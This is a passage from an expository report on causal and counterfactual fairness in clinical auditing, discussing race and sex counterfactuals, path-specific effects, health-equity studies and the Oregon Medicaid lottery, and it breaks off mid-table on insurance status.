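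The list is useful, but the paper's larger claim is less convincing. Kasirzadeh and Smart suggest that counterfactual fairness may be compatible only with the outdated view that race is a biological trait. They reach this conclusion by ruling out two other views. Skeptics deny that races exist. Constructivists, who think that societies created racial categories, treat race as a concept for fighting injustice, which Kasirzadeh and Smart say arguably cannot be varied on its own. But a causal model does not have to specify what race is, and a social position can affect how people are treated. The paper also describes counterfactual fairness inaccurately in places, saying that it holds everything else about the person constant, which is true only of the single-field test.

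### If race consists of social facts

Kohler-Hausmann thinks the debate about manipulation misses the real problem. On the constructivist view, racial categories in the United States come from slavery, colonization, segregation and other practices, and race is a system of social meanings rather than a property of a person's body. To isolate the effect of race, a researcher has to hold things like schooling and neighborhood constant. If those are part of what race is, little is left to study except skin color and other outward signs. She compares this to trying to measure the effect of being Germany rather than Uruguay after removing each country's history, institutions, culture and language.

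The usual counterfactual test of discrimination changes only a person's race. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) identifies this test in audit studies and in fairness criteria for algorithms, and describes the test in US employment law of whether an outcome would have happened "but for" the person's sex.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the objection to causal graphs. An arrow in such a graph stands for a mechanism that someone could alter without disturbing the others, an assumption known as modularity. Their example is a graph with arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the pope is infallible. Modularity implies that if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would still mean what it means now and have the same other effects. But Mass is part of what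 Catholicism is, so the relation is constitutive, like that between hydrogen and water, rather than causal.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this argument to graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. A standard causal graph shows sex influencing the choice of department, which influences admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association between men and mathematics is part of what sex means in society, so an analyst who removes it is no longer studying sex as it exists.

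How much of this applies to a clinical audit depends on what the audit holds constant. In the earlier example of a care program, counterfactual fairness changes access to clinics along with group membership, so the counterfactual patient has 6 visits whether poor access is an effect of belonging to the group or part of it. The assumption most open to doubt is that U, the patient's background factor, stays the same. A constructivist can reasonably doubt that living as another race would leave anything about a person unchanged except some of their biology. The constructivist objection is stronger against an audit that holds access constant, because access may be part of what it means to belong to the group.

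The argument also depends on which features are constitutive, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't say how to tell. Neighborhood is a plausible candidate in a segregated city, but a potassium level isn't, even if race affects it through diet or medical care. They accept that an experimenter can easily tell a decision-maker about a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility, and deny only that the response isolates the effect of being Catholic in general. That concession may be enough for an auditor who wants to know how doctors respond to a particular kind of patient.

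*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses backtracking counterfactuals to try to avoid modularity. The auditor keeps the causal rules intact and asks what earlier circumstances would have accompanied a different race. This fits the idea that race comes with a history, but the auditor still has to choose among many possible histories.

### Changing what the clinician sees

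In the 1984 television sketch that Kohler-Hausmann's title refers to, the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white makeup and goes around New York. A shop gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral or identification. The makeup changes only how other people see him, not his past.

In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin used this idea to reply formally to the manipulation objection. They study the decision-maker instead of the person whose race is at issue. For a clinical audit, the question becomes how a doctor would have decided if they had perceived the patient as white. An experimenter can vary that perception at a definite moment without changing anything already in the patient's record. *Inferential challenges* reports that researchers have described a similar design as a well-defined intervention. That design randomly assigns a race to fictitious patients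 and compares clinicians' diagnoses or treatments.

This reply justifies the paired-case audit, which uses written patient cases that differ only in a word, name or phrase signaling race or gender. The justification is even stronger for audits of software, because the auditor controls the whole input and does not need to know whether a language model perceives anything.

Weinberger prefers to say that such experiments manipulate a signal. In a well-known study, researchers sent employers résumés with stereotypically Black or white names, and the names affected how many callbacks the résumés got. We can interpret this result without knowing how many people sat on each hiring committee or what each of them perceived. But the name has to carry information only about race. If doctors also take a name as a sign of income, the audit may partly measure their response to poverty.

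Kohler-Hausmann objects that the same credential can mean different things for different people. A high school diploma may suggest a worse school when the applicant is Black, because segregation and neglect have left many cities with unequal schools. Similarly, "missed two appointments" in a clinical case might suggest a transport problem in one patient and carelessness in another. She still considers audit studies valuable, but thinks they reveal discrimination because most people already believe that applicants with these credentials deserve the same response, rather than because the experiment has isolated race. A hospital auditor therefore has to give moral and medical reasons, as well as statistical ones, for choosing which characteristics to match.

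Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, develop the point about perception. As Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, summarizes their argument, a cue that changes the race someone perceives may change other perceptions too, and this is partly what makes it a racial cue. Leavitt answers that an effect of race does not have to hold everything else equal. Let y(r, v) be a clinician's decision about a patient of race r with other features v. An effect of race is then

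y(Black, v) − y(white, v′)

where v and v′ may be the same or different. Both terms describe one clinician's responses to two possible patients, so nobody has to change race. If the other features have the same distribution for both races, the result is the all-else-equal effect. If each race keeps its own distribution, it is the within-race effect.

In an invented example, clinicians refer 80% of patients who have a regular doctor to a specialist and 40% of those who don't, whatever their race. In the local population, 75% of white patients and 50% of Black patients have a regular doctor. The all-else-equal effect of race is zero. The within-race effect is a ten-percentage-point disadvantage for Black patients, because clinicians would refer 60% of typical Black patients and 70% of typical white patients.

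Leavitt found such a divergence when reanalyzing an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning. Hispanic voters favored Hispanic candidates by the within-race measure, but the all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero. A single randomized experiment can supply both figures. Auditors who report only one have already chosen what counts as an effect of race. Whether a hospital should be held responsible for the ten points depends on which causal routes are unfair.

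Experiments on perception leave out much of what happens before the encounter. For example, a triage nurse's perception of a patient's race cannot explain why that patient has no regular doctor. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that anyone using their approach must be willing to excuse the decision-maker from responsibility for earlier events. Their approach also doesn't work for a risk score such as PREVENT, because there is no perceived race to vary and race can affect the score only through inputs such as blood pressure.

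### Changing neighborhood or schooling

Another approach replaces race with components that a policy could change. The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow describe race as a "bundle of sticks", including names, dialect and neighborhood, and propose studying one at a time. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, apply a related idea to health data. When a regression adjusts for early-life family and neighborhood circumstances, they interpret the remaining racial difference, under certain conditions, as the inequality that would persist if both groups had the same distribution of those circumstances. The imagined intervention leaves everyone's race unchanged and gives each Black person a socioeconomic level drawn at random from the white distribution.

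In the invented referral example, the corresponding intervention would give 75% of Black patients a regular doctor. Clinicians would then refer 70% of both groups, closing the gap. A health system could act on that result, but not on the bare finding that race had an effect.

This reply justifies audits of hospital records, where the auditor cannot assign anything at random, provided that the records contain the right components and no unmeasured factor distorts the comparison. It does not establish whether a hospital treated a particular patient unfairly. Kohler-Hausmann also asks why the relation between race and health would stay the same in a society with a radically different distribution of wealth and neighborhoods. Her doubt is more serious when the imagined change is larger. Finding regular doctors for a few thousand patients would probably not change what race means in a city, but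 ending residential segregation might.

### A test of treatment, not of identity

In *How I Would have been Differently Treated*, Loi, Nappo and Viganò (2023) defend the attribute counterfactual itself, but for a limited purpose. They argue that a process discriminates against someone only if it would have treated them differently, or with a different probability, had they belonged to another socially important group. A process can still be unfair without such a difference, and the difference alone does not prove that anyone acted wrongly. For example, a job that needs Spanish may require a Spanish test, which an applicant who is not Hispanic and never studied the language might have passed had he been Hispanic.

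The comparison imagines a world close to the actual one, where groups keep their present social meanings and the causal structure stays the same, but one person's group membership changes, along with whatever follows from it. Loi and colleagues say it is enough to ask how the process would treat people in the other group who share the person's features, except those shaped by group membership, without having to find the same individual in that world. In the care program, that means comparing a patient in group 1 with patients in group 0 who have the same U.

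Two of their examples show what the test detects. In one, a company installs machines that only workers at least 1.75 meters tall can operate, and many women lose their jobs. The process fails the test because sex affects height. In the other, an imaginary country grants parole according to age, and women there happen to have a different age distribution from men. Sex doesn't affect age, so the unequal parole rates are not discrimination by this standard, though they may be unfair in some other way.

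With this reply, auditors can still defend the full counterfactual fairness audit, including the Stanford study that generated patient records with a neural network, but they can't claim to know what a particular person's life would have been like in another group. The reply doesn't help anyone discover U or decide which features group membership has shaped, so every doubt about the equations remains.

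The test also misses a kind of case that matters in a clinic. Suppose a doctor wrongly infers from a surname that a patient is Hispanic and gives them worse care as a result. The patient is harmed as much as if the doctor had been right, but Loi and colleagues would not count this as discrimination because they require the patient to actually belong to the group. An audit based on perceived group membership would catch it.

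### Sex and gender

The sex field in a medical record can stand for two things. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use "sex" for physical features such as hormones, chromosomes and reproductive organs, and note that "gender" usually refers to the social meanings and practices attached to them. Some philosophers extend the constructivist objection to sex discrimination. The objection is persuasive for questions about how doctors respond to a patient as a woman, but weak for questions about how hormones affect a laboratory result, because that effect does not depend on what society thinks of women.

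A paired-case audit that changes "Mr" to "Mrs" changes both the patient's sex and gender. A doctor might respond to the change because a disease is less common in women, or because the doctor takes women's reports of pain less seriously. The first reason may be medically sound, unlike the second, but either could produce the same difference in decisions. A single field for sex and gender works even less well for some transgender patients, whose hormones, organs and social treatment may not all match one entry.

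Doctors check patients with chest pain for a heart attack, for example, by measuring troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases into the blood. Healthy women tend to have lower levels than healthy men, so some laboratories use a lower cutoff for women. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man's reading is always twice that of a woman with the same injury. One hospital keeps every patient with a reading of at least 30 for further tests. Another keeps men with a reading of at least 30 and women with a reading of at least 15.

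| Woman's reading | Reading as a man with the same injury | Single limit: woman / man | Separate limits: woman / man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | home / home | home / home |
| 20 | 40 | home / keep | keep / keep |
| 40 | 80 | keep / keep | keep / keep |

The single limit treats identical readings identically, so it passes the single-field test. But under that limit, a woman with a reading of 20 goes home, while a man with the same injury stays. Under the second hospital's separate limits, both stay. If an auditor changes "female" to "male" and leaves the reading at 20, however, the second hospital's decision switches from keep to home, so its rule fails the test even though it catches injured women whom the single limit misses. Identical treatment is the wrong standard here because the same reading means a more serious injury in a woman.

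Counterfactual fairness gives the better answer in this example because it changes the reading along with the sex. But the doubling is a strong assumption. Laboratories set limits from groups of healthy people, and those limits don't show what any one woman's reading would have been if she were a man. They also don't show whether women with readings between 15 and 30 benefit from staying, which is a question about treatment counterfactuals.

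In other cases, sex changes the need for care, and even counterfactual fairness is the wrong standard. Kasirzadeh and Smart mention prostate cancer screening as a case where medicine accepts the use of protected attributes. A clinic that offers it only to patients with a prostate violates counterfactual fairness, because many women would have been offered it had they been male, but no one would correct this by screening patients who have no prostate.

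This doesn't justify every difference by sex. To find out whether doctors dismiss women's chest pain, an auditor could write two cases with the same symptoms, one about a woman with a reading of 20 and one about a man with a reading of 40. If doctors keep the man in the hospital and send the woman home, they may have overlooked that the limits differ by sex, taken her symptoms less seriously or assumed that heart attacks are rarer in women. The auditor could separate these explanations by printing the correct limit beside each result and asking the doctors to estimate the chance of a heart attack before they decide.

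## Which routes from race or gender to a decision are unfair?

Counterfactual fairness forbids every effect of race or gender on a decision, including effects that almost nobody objects to, such as offering prostate screening only to patients with a prostate. Path-specific fairness forbids only the effects that occur through causal routes judged unfair. An auditor who applies it has to separate the routes and then give a medical, ethical or legal reason for accepting or rejecting each one. A standard method exists for separating them, but its results depend heavily on how the auditor sorts the variables.

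### Why judge the routes separately?

*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) revisits the Berkeley admissions data, in which women applied more often to competitive departments. A university that looked at gender when choosing between applicants would be discriminating. It might still be acceptable to consider which department an applicant chose, even though gender influences that choice. The paper links this distinction to the US legal doctrines of disparate treatment, which covers using the protected attribute itself, and disparate impact, which covers neutral rules that disadvantage a group. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that the business needs it.

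An intensive care unit that gives priority to the sickest patients may admit more people of one race or gender, and severity is a good medical reason for the difference. A rule that favors patients with more test results on file would be harder to defend if doctors order fewer tests for one group.

Separating the routes can also reveal effects that cancel out. In one of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, the women at a company do better work than the men, worth one more unit of pay, but a biased executive adds one unit to every man's pay. Each woman earns what she would have earned as a man. The company therefore satisfies counterfactual fairness while underpaying women for their work.

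According to *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), which routes are unfair depends on ethical standards and context. Two auditors who accept the same estimates could therefore disagree about whether a policy is fair.

### The standard fairness model

Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model sorts all the variables into four groups. They write X for the protected attribute, which is A in the notation used so far.

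| Group | Definition | Example from a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A | The protected attribute | Race or gender |
| Z | Confounders, which A does not influence but may be associated with | Age |
| W | Mediators, which A may influence | Diagnoses, laboratory results |
| Y | The result under study | A decision, a diagnosis or a death |

The direct effect follows the direct path from A to Y, and the indirect effect runs through W. The spurious effect is the association due to back-door paths through Z, for example when one group happens to be younger.

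To define these effects, let Y(1, W(0)) be the result for a patient who belongs to group 1 but whose mediators have the values they would have had in group 0. The gap between the groups, E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0], is then the sum of three parts:

Direct = E[Y(1, W(0)) − Y(0, W(0)) | A = 0]

Indirect = E[Y(1, W(1)) − Y(1, W(0)) | A = 0]

Spurious = E[Y(1, W(1)) | A = 1] − E[Y(1, W(1)) | A = 0]

Suppose group 0 is white and group 1 is Black. The direct effect is how much white patients' results would change if doctors treated them as Black but their records stayed the same. The indirect effect is the further change if their records also became what they would have been had the patients been Black. The spurious effect is the remaining gap between these patients' results and those of actual Black patients. Plečko and Bareinboim define the indirect effect in the opposite direction and subtract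 it, so readers need to check which sign convention a published figure uses.

*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) calls a predictor causally fair if the effect is zero along every route the auditor has chosen to eliminate. To estimate the effects from records, an auditor can use a formula that Plečko (2026), in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, gives in a more general form:

E[Y(a, W(b)) | A = c] = Σ E[Y | A = a, z, w] · P(w | A = b, z) · P(z | A = c)

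The sum runs over all values of z and w. It combines how group a's results depend on the record with the mediators of group b and the confounders of group c, all of which appear in the data. The formula is valid only if no unmeasured factor influences more than one of the four groups of variables, except that a shared history may influence both A and Z.

Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the causal arrows within Z, or within W, make no difference to these effects. An auditor can therefore leave most of the causal graph unspecified, which saves a lot of work when there are thousands of variables. It still matters whether a variable is in Z or in W.

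### Deaths after intensive care

Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025), in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, used the model to study deaths in hospital after admission to intensive care. The Australian data covered 1,035,890 patients at 181 hospitals from 2018 to 2024, including 38,736 Indigenous patients. They ran the same analysis on 38,844 white and African-American patients at a Boston hospital, including 4,640 African-American patients.

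The confounders were age, sex and, in Australia only, the socioeconomic ranking of the patient's postcode. The mediators were chronic illness, the diagnosis at admission, the severity of the illness and whether the admission was planned. The table shows how many percentage points each route added to the minority group's death rate.

| | Indigenous patients, Australia | African-American patients, Boston |
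|---|---|---|
| Spurious | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| Indirect | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| Direct | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Difference in death rate | +0.4 | −0.8 |

The overall differences in death rate have opposite signs in Australia and Boston, but each component has the same sign in both. Minority patients were younger, on average by 13.6 years in Australia and 6.3 in Boston, which lowered their death rate. They also had worse chronic health and more unplanned admissions, which raised it. Among patients alike in every recorded respect, minority patients were slightly less likely to die.

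Plečko and colleagues doubt that the direct effect means intensive care units treat minority patients better. It appeared mainly among patients admitted for medical reasons rather than surgery, and in two populations with very different ancestry, so they also consider a biological explanation unlikely. They suspect that people with poor access to primary care enter intensive care with conditions that a family doctor could have treated earlier. Minority patients in intensive care would then be less ill, on average, than their records suggest.

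Some of the evidence supports this explanation. After adjustment for age, Indigenous Australians were 182% more likely than other Australians to enter intensive care for a medical reason, but 14% less likely to enter it after planned surgery. The survival advantage tended to be larger for the ages and types of admission where Indigenous people were most overrepresented (correlation 0.45). Indigenous survivors were also more likely to return to intensive care. However, the explanation is plausible but unproven, because the correlation comes from only twelve combinations of age and admission type and the team had no figures on how common the underlying diseases were.

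If they are right, an apparent advantage for minority patients reflects poor care earlier on. The team warns that the sign of an effect, positive or negative, does not settle whether a group suffers discrimination. A "direct" effect here is only one that does not pass through the recorded mediators, so it can include the influence of events long before the patient reached the hospital.

In the 2026 follow-up, Plečko tracked survival for 180 days among 249,958 Australian patients. The indirect effect had reduced Indigenous patients' survival by almost three percentage points by day 50 and continued to grow. The direct and spurious effects offset it, so the survival gap between Indigenous and other patients was close to zero by day 180, and an auditor who compared only survival rates would have missed the indirect effect.

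### A pipeline for health records

*A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data* (Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues, 2026) turns the standard fairness model into a procedure for auditing and retraining software that predicts disease. The researchers tried it on four conditions, using records of about 5.3 million patients at an urban medical center for heart attack, lupus and type 2 diabetes, and billing records of 25 million people on Medicaid in 11 states for schizophrenia. For each condition, the software predicts which at-risk patients will later have the condition in their records.

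The auditor first chooses an attribute for which medical research already reports a disparity. Kashyap and colleagues chose gender for heart attack, which doctors miss more often in women, and for lupus, which doctors miss more often in men. They chose race for type 2 diabetes, which is more common among Black patients, and for schizophrenia, which doctors overdiagnose in Black patients.

Next, the auditor puts the clinical record in W and puts other demographic details, illnesses known at the start, and the number of health care visits a year in Z. This sorting is the same for every disease, so the auditor doesn't have to draw a new causal graph for each one.

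The auditor then estimates the three effects from the data. The team used a doubly robust method, which combines a model of the outcome with a model of group membership and needs only one of them to be right. In tests on artificial data with known effects, the estimates still had large errors when records had 500 or more features. With 750 features and 100,000 patients, estimates of the direct effect were off by 32% on average and those of the indirect effect by 53%. With 10,000 patients, the errors were 79% and 124%.

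Keeping only the 20% of features that best predicted the outcome cut the errors for 100,000 patients to 11% and 18%. With 1,250 features, however, the same selection raised them from 10% to 32% and from 30% to 93%. The real records had 768 features for three of the diseases and 1,570 for schizophrenia. The artificial data also followed the standard fairness model exactly, so these tests don't measure errors from putting a variable in the wrong group.

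After training an ordinary model, the auditor compares its effects with those in the data and decides which to reduce. The table gives both sets of effects in percentage points, with the data before the arrow and the model after it. Group 1 is men for the first two diseases and Black patients for the others.

| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.3 → 7.3 | 0.8 → 15.3 | −0.1 → −0.5 |
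| Lupus | −0.2 → −3.8 | 0.0 → −1.2 | 0.0 → −0.2 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 1.4 → 3.3 | 0.5 → 5.9 | 0.2 → 0.3 |
| Schizophrenia | 1.8 → 12.0 | 1.7 → 1.5 | −1.6 → −6.9 |

For heart attack and diabetes, the team chose to reduce both the direct and the indirect effect. For lupus, they chose to reduce the direct effect. For schizophrenia, they prioritized the direct effect, because it matches the known overdiagnosis, and made the spurious effect a secondary target.

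The last step is to retrain the model in several ways and compare the results. Some methods penalize the model for the chosen effects or reweight the data to block them. Simpler methods drop the features that differ most between the groups, or keep those that best balance predictive value and similarity across groups. The team measured accuracy by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

- **Heart attack:** Reweighting removed the direct effect and barely changed the AUC (0.808, against 0.812 for the ordinary model), but it left an indirect effect of 10.7 points. Dropping the features that differed most between men and women cut the indirect effect to 2.7 points and the AUC to 0.695.
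- **Lupus:** Dropping such features made the direct effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. The AUC was 0.680, against 0.625 for the ordinary model, though both figures are imprecise.
- **Type 2 diabetes:** A penalty on all three effects removed the direct and indirect effects, with an AUC of 0.689. Reweighting had the best AUC, 0.743, but left effects of 2.0 and 4.1 points.
- **Schizophrenia:** Balancing predictive value against similarity removed the direct effect at almost no cost (0.758 against 0.759), but the spurious effect hardly moved. Penalizing only the indirect effect made the direct effect worse, raising it from 12.0 to 17.7 points.

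No method was best for all four diseases, and the methods designed for causal fairness did not consistently beat simple feature selection. A penalty based on equalized odds lowered the AUC to below 0.5 for every disease except lupus. Kashyap and colleagues reasonably advise trying several methods each time.

The claim that ordinary training greatly increases unfairness is less secure. The figures for the data use actual diagnoses, but those for the model use yes-or-no predictions, with a cut-off that balances missed cases against false alarms. When a diagnosis is uncommon, such a cut-off can flag far more patients than will receive it. Suppose 2% of men and 1% of women get a diagnosis, and the model flags 40% of men and 20% of women. The rate for men is twice the rate for women in both cases, but the gap grows from 1 percentage point to 20.

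The direct effects are also doubtful. When the team retrained the lupus model without race or gender, its measured direct effect grew from −3.8 to −8.9 points. But in this framework, gender can't directly affect a model that doesn't use it as an input, because W and Z alone determine the output, so the −8.9 points must be estimation error. The error probably arose because the team estimated effects from a reduced set of features, which makes any effect of gender through a discarded feature count as direct. The heart attack model still had a measured direct effect of 5.8 points without race or gender, so much of its original 7.3 points may be the same kind of error.

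Kashyap and colleagues also interpret the sign of the indirect effect inconsistently. For heart attack, they take a positive indirect effect to mean that a record typical of men (group 1) makes a diagnosis more likely. For diabetes and schizophrenia, they take it to mean that a record typical of white patients (group 0) does. They calculate total effects by adding the direct and indirect effects, which is consistent only with the heart attack interpretation. If the totals are right, records typical of Black patients raise the predicted risk of diabetes, the opposite of what they conclude.

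### Is use of health care a confounder or a mediator?

The pipeline's main assumption is that use of health care belongs in Z. Kashyap and colleagues treat the number of visits as a stand-in for social conditions, such as access to care and trust in the health system, that share a history with race. But Z is only for variables that the attribute does not influence. If Black patients go to clinics less often because clinics treat them worse, race affects their use of care, and use of care is a mediator. Plečko and colleagues' explanation for the intensive care results also depends on minority status reducing a patient's access to primary care. They count chronic illness as a mediator too, whereas Kashyap and colleagues put illnesses known at the start in Z.

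Illness also affects how often people see a doctor, so a mediator influences a supposed confounder, which the standard fairness model doesn't allow. Age is a much safer choice for Z, and *FairCauseSyn* (2025), which also applies the model to health data, gives it as the example.

An invented example shows how much depends on this choice. A program selects patients for an early heart scan. In the population it serves, 75% of white patients and 25% of Black patients see a doctor regularly. In both groups, doctors have recorded a warning sign for 60% of those who see a doctor regularly and 20% of the others. The program selects every white patient with a recorded sign but only 80% of the Black patients with one. It therefore selects 50% of white patients and 24% of Black patients.

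The formula divides this gap of 26 percentage points as follows:

| | Use of care in Z | Use of care in W |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −10 | −10 |
| Indirect | 0 | −16 |
| Spurious | −16 | 0 |
| Total | −26 | −26 |

If the auditor puts use of care in Z, the audit compares patients who see a doctor equally often. Warning signs are then equally common in both groups, so there is no indirect effect. If the auditor puts it in W instead, the same 16 points count as an effect of race, because race reduces visits and fewer visits mean fewer recorded signs.

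Suppose the hospital has decided to eliminate direct and indirect effects, and it stops the program from reading race. The program now selects 50% of white patients and 30% of Black patients. With the same data, this program passes the audit if use of care is in Z, because the remaining 20-point gap is then spurious, but fails if use of care is in W, because the whole gap is then indirect.

The direct effect in the table is the same in both columns because it is an average over white patients only. Kashyap and colleagues average over everyone, so their direct effect can differ between the columns. If the two groups were the same size, the original program's direct effect by their method would be −8 points with use of care in Z and −10 with it in W.

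This matters most for the schizophrenia model of Kashyap and colleagues. Its spurious effect of −6.9 points comes through gender and ten measures of health care use. If race influences how often patients get care, part of that figure is an indirect effect, and retraining the model to remove only the direct effect would leave that part in place. Kashyap and colleagues report effects only for their own sorting of the variables, so we can't tell how large that part is.

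The intensive care studies are open to a similar objection. Plečko argues that Indigenous status and socioeconomic position have common historical causes and that neither causes the other. But if employers discriminate against Indigenous applicants today, Indigenous status affects income. Lower socioeconomic position raises the risk of death, so moving it into W would probably make the harmful indirect effect larger than 2.7 points. It would also make the benefit of being younger look larger, because the spurious effect would no longer include the disadvantage that offsets it.

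An auditor can at least run the analysis both ways and report whether the verdict changes. When race and use of care share a history and race also affects use of care, neither version is right, and the auditor can't divide the 16 points between the two routes from the records alone. An auditor who thinks patients shouldn't lose out because they see doctors less often, whatever the reason, may not need that division and can try to reduce the sum of the indirect and spurious effects.

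Moving use of care into W does not show that its effect is unfair, because W also contains routes that a doctor may have good reason to accept. Race might affect the warning signs in a record both through fewer visits and through a real difference in heart disease, and the standard fairness model combines these into one indirect effect. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) describes a version of counterfactual fairness in which only some arrows in the causal graph carry the changed attribute, so an auditor could reject the route through visits and accept the one through illness. But the auditor would then have to draw the arrows within W, which the standard fairness model was meant to avoid.

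## How does insurance status differ from race and sex, causally and in law?

Insurance status is easier to study than race or sex because people gain and lose coverage, and a state can even assign it by lottery. Oregon's 2008 lottery let researchers measure how coverage affected the people who got it, but not how a doctor or a program responds to the word "uninsured" in a record. Coverage also depends on age, disability and work, and race has part of its effect through coverage, so an auditor who adjusts for insurance status no longer measures the full effect of race. In US law, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care, covers race and sex but not insurance status.

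### Changing coverage without changing the patient

A patient's insurance can change without making her a different patient. If a woman loses her job in March and her insurance in April, her schooling, diagnoses and earlier treatment stay as they were. Some scholars object to racial counterfactuals because they think no intervention could change a patient's race and leave the same patient, but this objection has little force for insurance status.

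The auditor still has to specify which insurance status replaces which. *The health conditions and the health care consumption of the uninsured* contrasts two experiments. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment gave every participant a plan and varied how much they paid out of pocket, so it measured the effect of more generous insurance. The Oregon lottery is closer to a comparison between Medicaid and no insurance.

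Comparing insured and uninsured people without an experiment can easily mislead. The same paper notes that less healthy people may be more likely to buy insurance, which could make insurance appear to cause illness. Policy changes sometimes provide a better comparison. *Medicaid enrollment among previously uninsured Americans and associated outcomes by race/ethnicity* describes how some states expanded Medicaid and others didn't, and cites estimates that expansion under the Affordable Care Act raised insurance coverage by 8.2 percentage points and access to primary care by 12.1.

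### The Oregon lottery

In 2008, Oregon held a lottery for a limited number of Medicaid places for low-income adults. According to *Heterogeneity within the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, 89,824 residents signed up and the state drew about 30,000 of them. Winners got only the chance to apply, and in the following year they were about 25 percentage points more likely than losers to have insurance (Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues, 2011, *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*).

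The lottery therefore randomized the chance to apply, not coverage itself. To get from one to the other, let Z be 1 for lottery winners and 0 for losers, C be 1 for people with coverage, and Y be an outcome:

Effect of coverage = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[C | Z = 1] − E[C | Z = 0])

If winning the Medicaid lottery raised coverage by 25 percentage points and emergency visits by 1.75 points, the estimated effect of coverage is 1.75 divided by 0.25, or 7 points, because the whole increase in visits is assigned to the quarter of winners whose coverage changed. This assumes that winning affected people only through coverage, and that it didn't lead anyone to go without insurance they would otherwise have had. The estimate applies only to people whose coverage depended on the draw. They were poor adults who wanted Medicaid, so it may not hold for a retired person or for someone who would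 never have applied.

The table gives the main findings from the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, and the Oregon Health Study Group's *About the Study*.

| Outcome | Effect of Medicaid coverage |
|---|---|
| Chance of a hospital admission | Up 30% |
| Chance of using outpatient care | Up 35% |
| Chance of an emergency department visit | Up 7 points, from 34.5% |
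| Emergency department visits per person, over about 18 months | Up 0.41, from 1.02 |
| Depression and medical debt | Lower |
| Physical health | No statistically significant effect |

The rise in emergency visits, which NBER reports from Portland-area hospitals, surprised people who expected coverage to move patients into primary care. The lack of a significant effect on physical health is harder to interpret. An Oregon investigator interviewed by ASHEcon, the American Society of Health Economists, said the blood pressure results were precise enough to exclude the improvements that earlier, non-randomized studies had found. Medicaid also led more people to take diabetes drugs, but the blood sugar results were not precise enough to rule out the benefit that trials of those drugs would predict.

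### Coverage and the word "uninsured"

These figures combine several effects. People with coverage see doctors more often and can afford more drugs, and clinicians may also treat them differently once they know who is paying. The lottery measures the total effect, but an auditor may want only the effect of clinicians treating patients differently.

If a hospital sends home an uninsured man with chest pain, an auditor could ask whether the hospital would have admitted him if he had been on Medicaid for the past year. With that coverage, he might have had more checkups and a diagnosis of heart disease on file. The auditor could instead ask whether the doctor would have admitted him if the same chart had said "Medicaid". The Oregon results are relevant to the first question, but they don't answer it for one patient or one hospital. The second question requires a paired-case audit, which researchers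 have also tried on language models.

The total effect of insurance on triage ratings and its direct effect, with symptoms held fixed, could have opposite signs. If coverage encourages people to come in with milder complaints, a triage nurse could rate insured patients as less urgent on average, even if she rated them as more urgent than uninsured patients with the same symptoms.

Insurance coverage can also be the decision being audited, rather than a patient attribute. *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2023) gives free health insurance as an example of a benefit that may help some groups more than others.

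### What else the insurance field records

In the United States, most people get Medicare at 65, and some get it earlier because of a disability. Medicaid is mainly for people on low incomes, and many workers get insurance through an employer. The insurance field in a hospital record therefore partly reflects age, health, income and work. An auditor who compares "public" with "private" patients is largely comparing older people with younger ones.

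A patient's recorded insurance status can also change because of the care under audit. Suppose 100 uninsured patients arrive at a hospital. Half need to stay two days and half need ten, and staff enroll in Medicaid everyone who stays longer than a week. If the record shows coverage at discharge, the uninsured patients all stayed two days and the Medicaid patients all stayed ten. The hospital would appear to discharge uninsured patients early, although all 100 arrived uninsured and stayed as long as they needed. An auditor should use the coverage a patient had before the decision being audited.

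### Auditing race with and without insurance

Race can affect work and income, and through them insurance coverage, so insurance is usually a mediator in an audit of race. In the hypothetical clinic below, doctors decide which patients to refer to a specialist.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share with insurance | 90% | 70% |
| Referred, if insured | 60% | 55% |
| Referred, if uninsured | 30% | 25% |
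| Referred, overall | 57% | 46% |

Without adjustment, doctors refer Black patients 11 percentage points less often than white patients. Adjusting for insurance reduces the gap to 5 points, which is the difference between Black and white patients with the same coverage. The other 6 points arise because a smaller share of Black patients is insured. If 90% of Black patients were insured, doctors would refer 52% of them.

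Both figures are correct if no unmeasured factor distorts the comparison. The 5-point gap better indicates whether doctors respond differently to Black and white patients. The 11-point gap is the total difference in what the two groups receive, and a clinic that could help people enroll in Medicaid has reason to care about all 11 points.

In an audit of insurance status, race is a confounder because it influences both coverage and referral. Within each race, doctors' referral rate is 30 percentage points higher for insured patients than for uninsured ones. If the clinic has equal numbers of Black and white patients, the crude gap is 32 points, so the auditor should adjust for race here.

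Adjusting for insurance can also create a racial gap where there is none. Suppose a hospital offers home nursing to every disabled patient and nobody else, and 20% of patients of each race are disabled. Patients get Medicaid if they are disabled or poor.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
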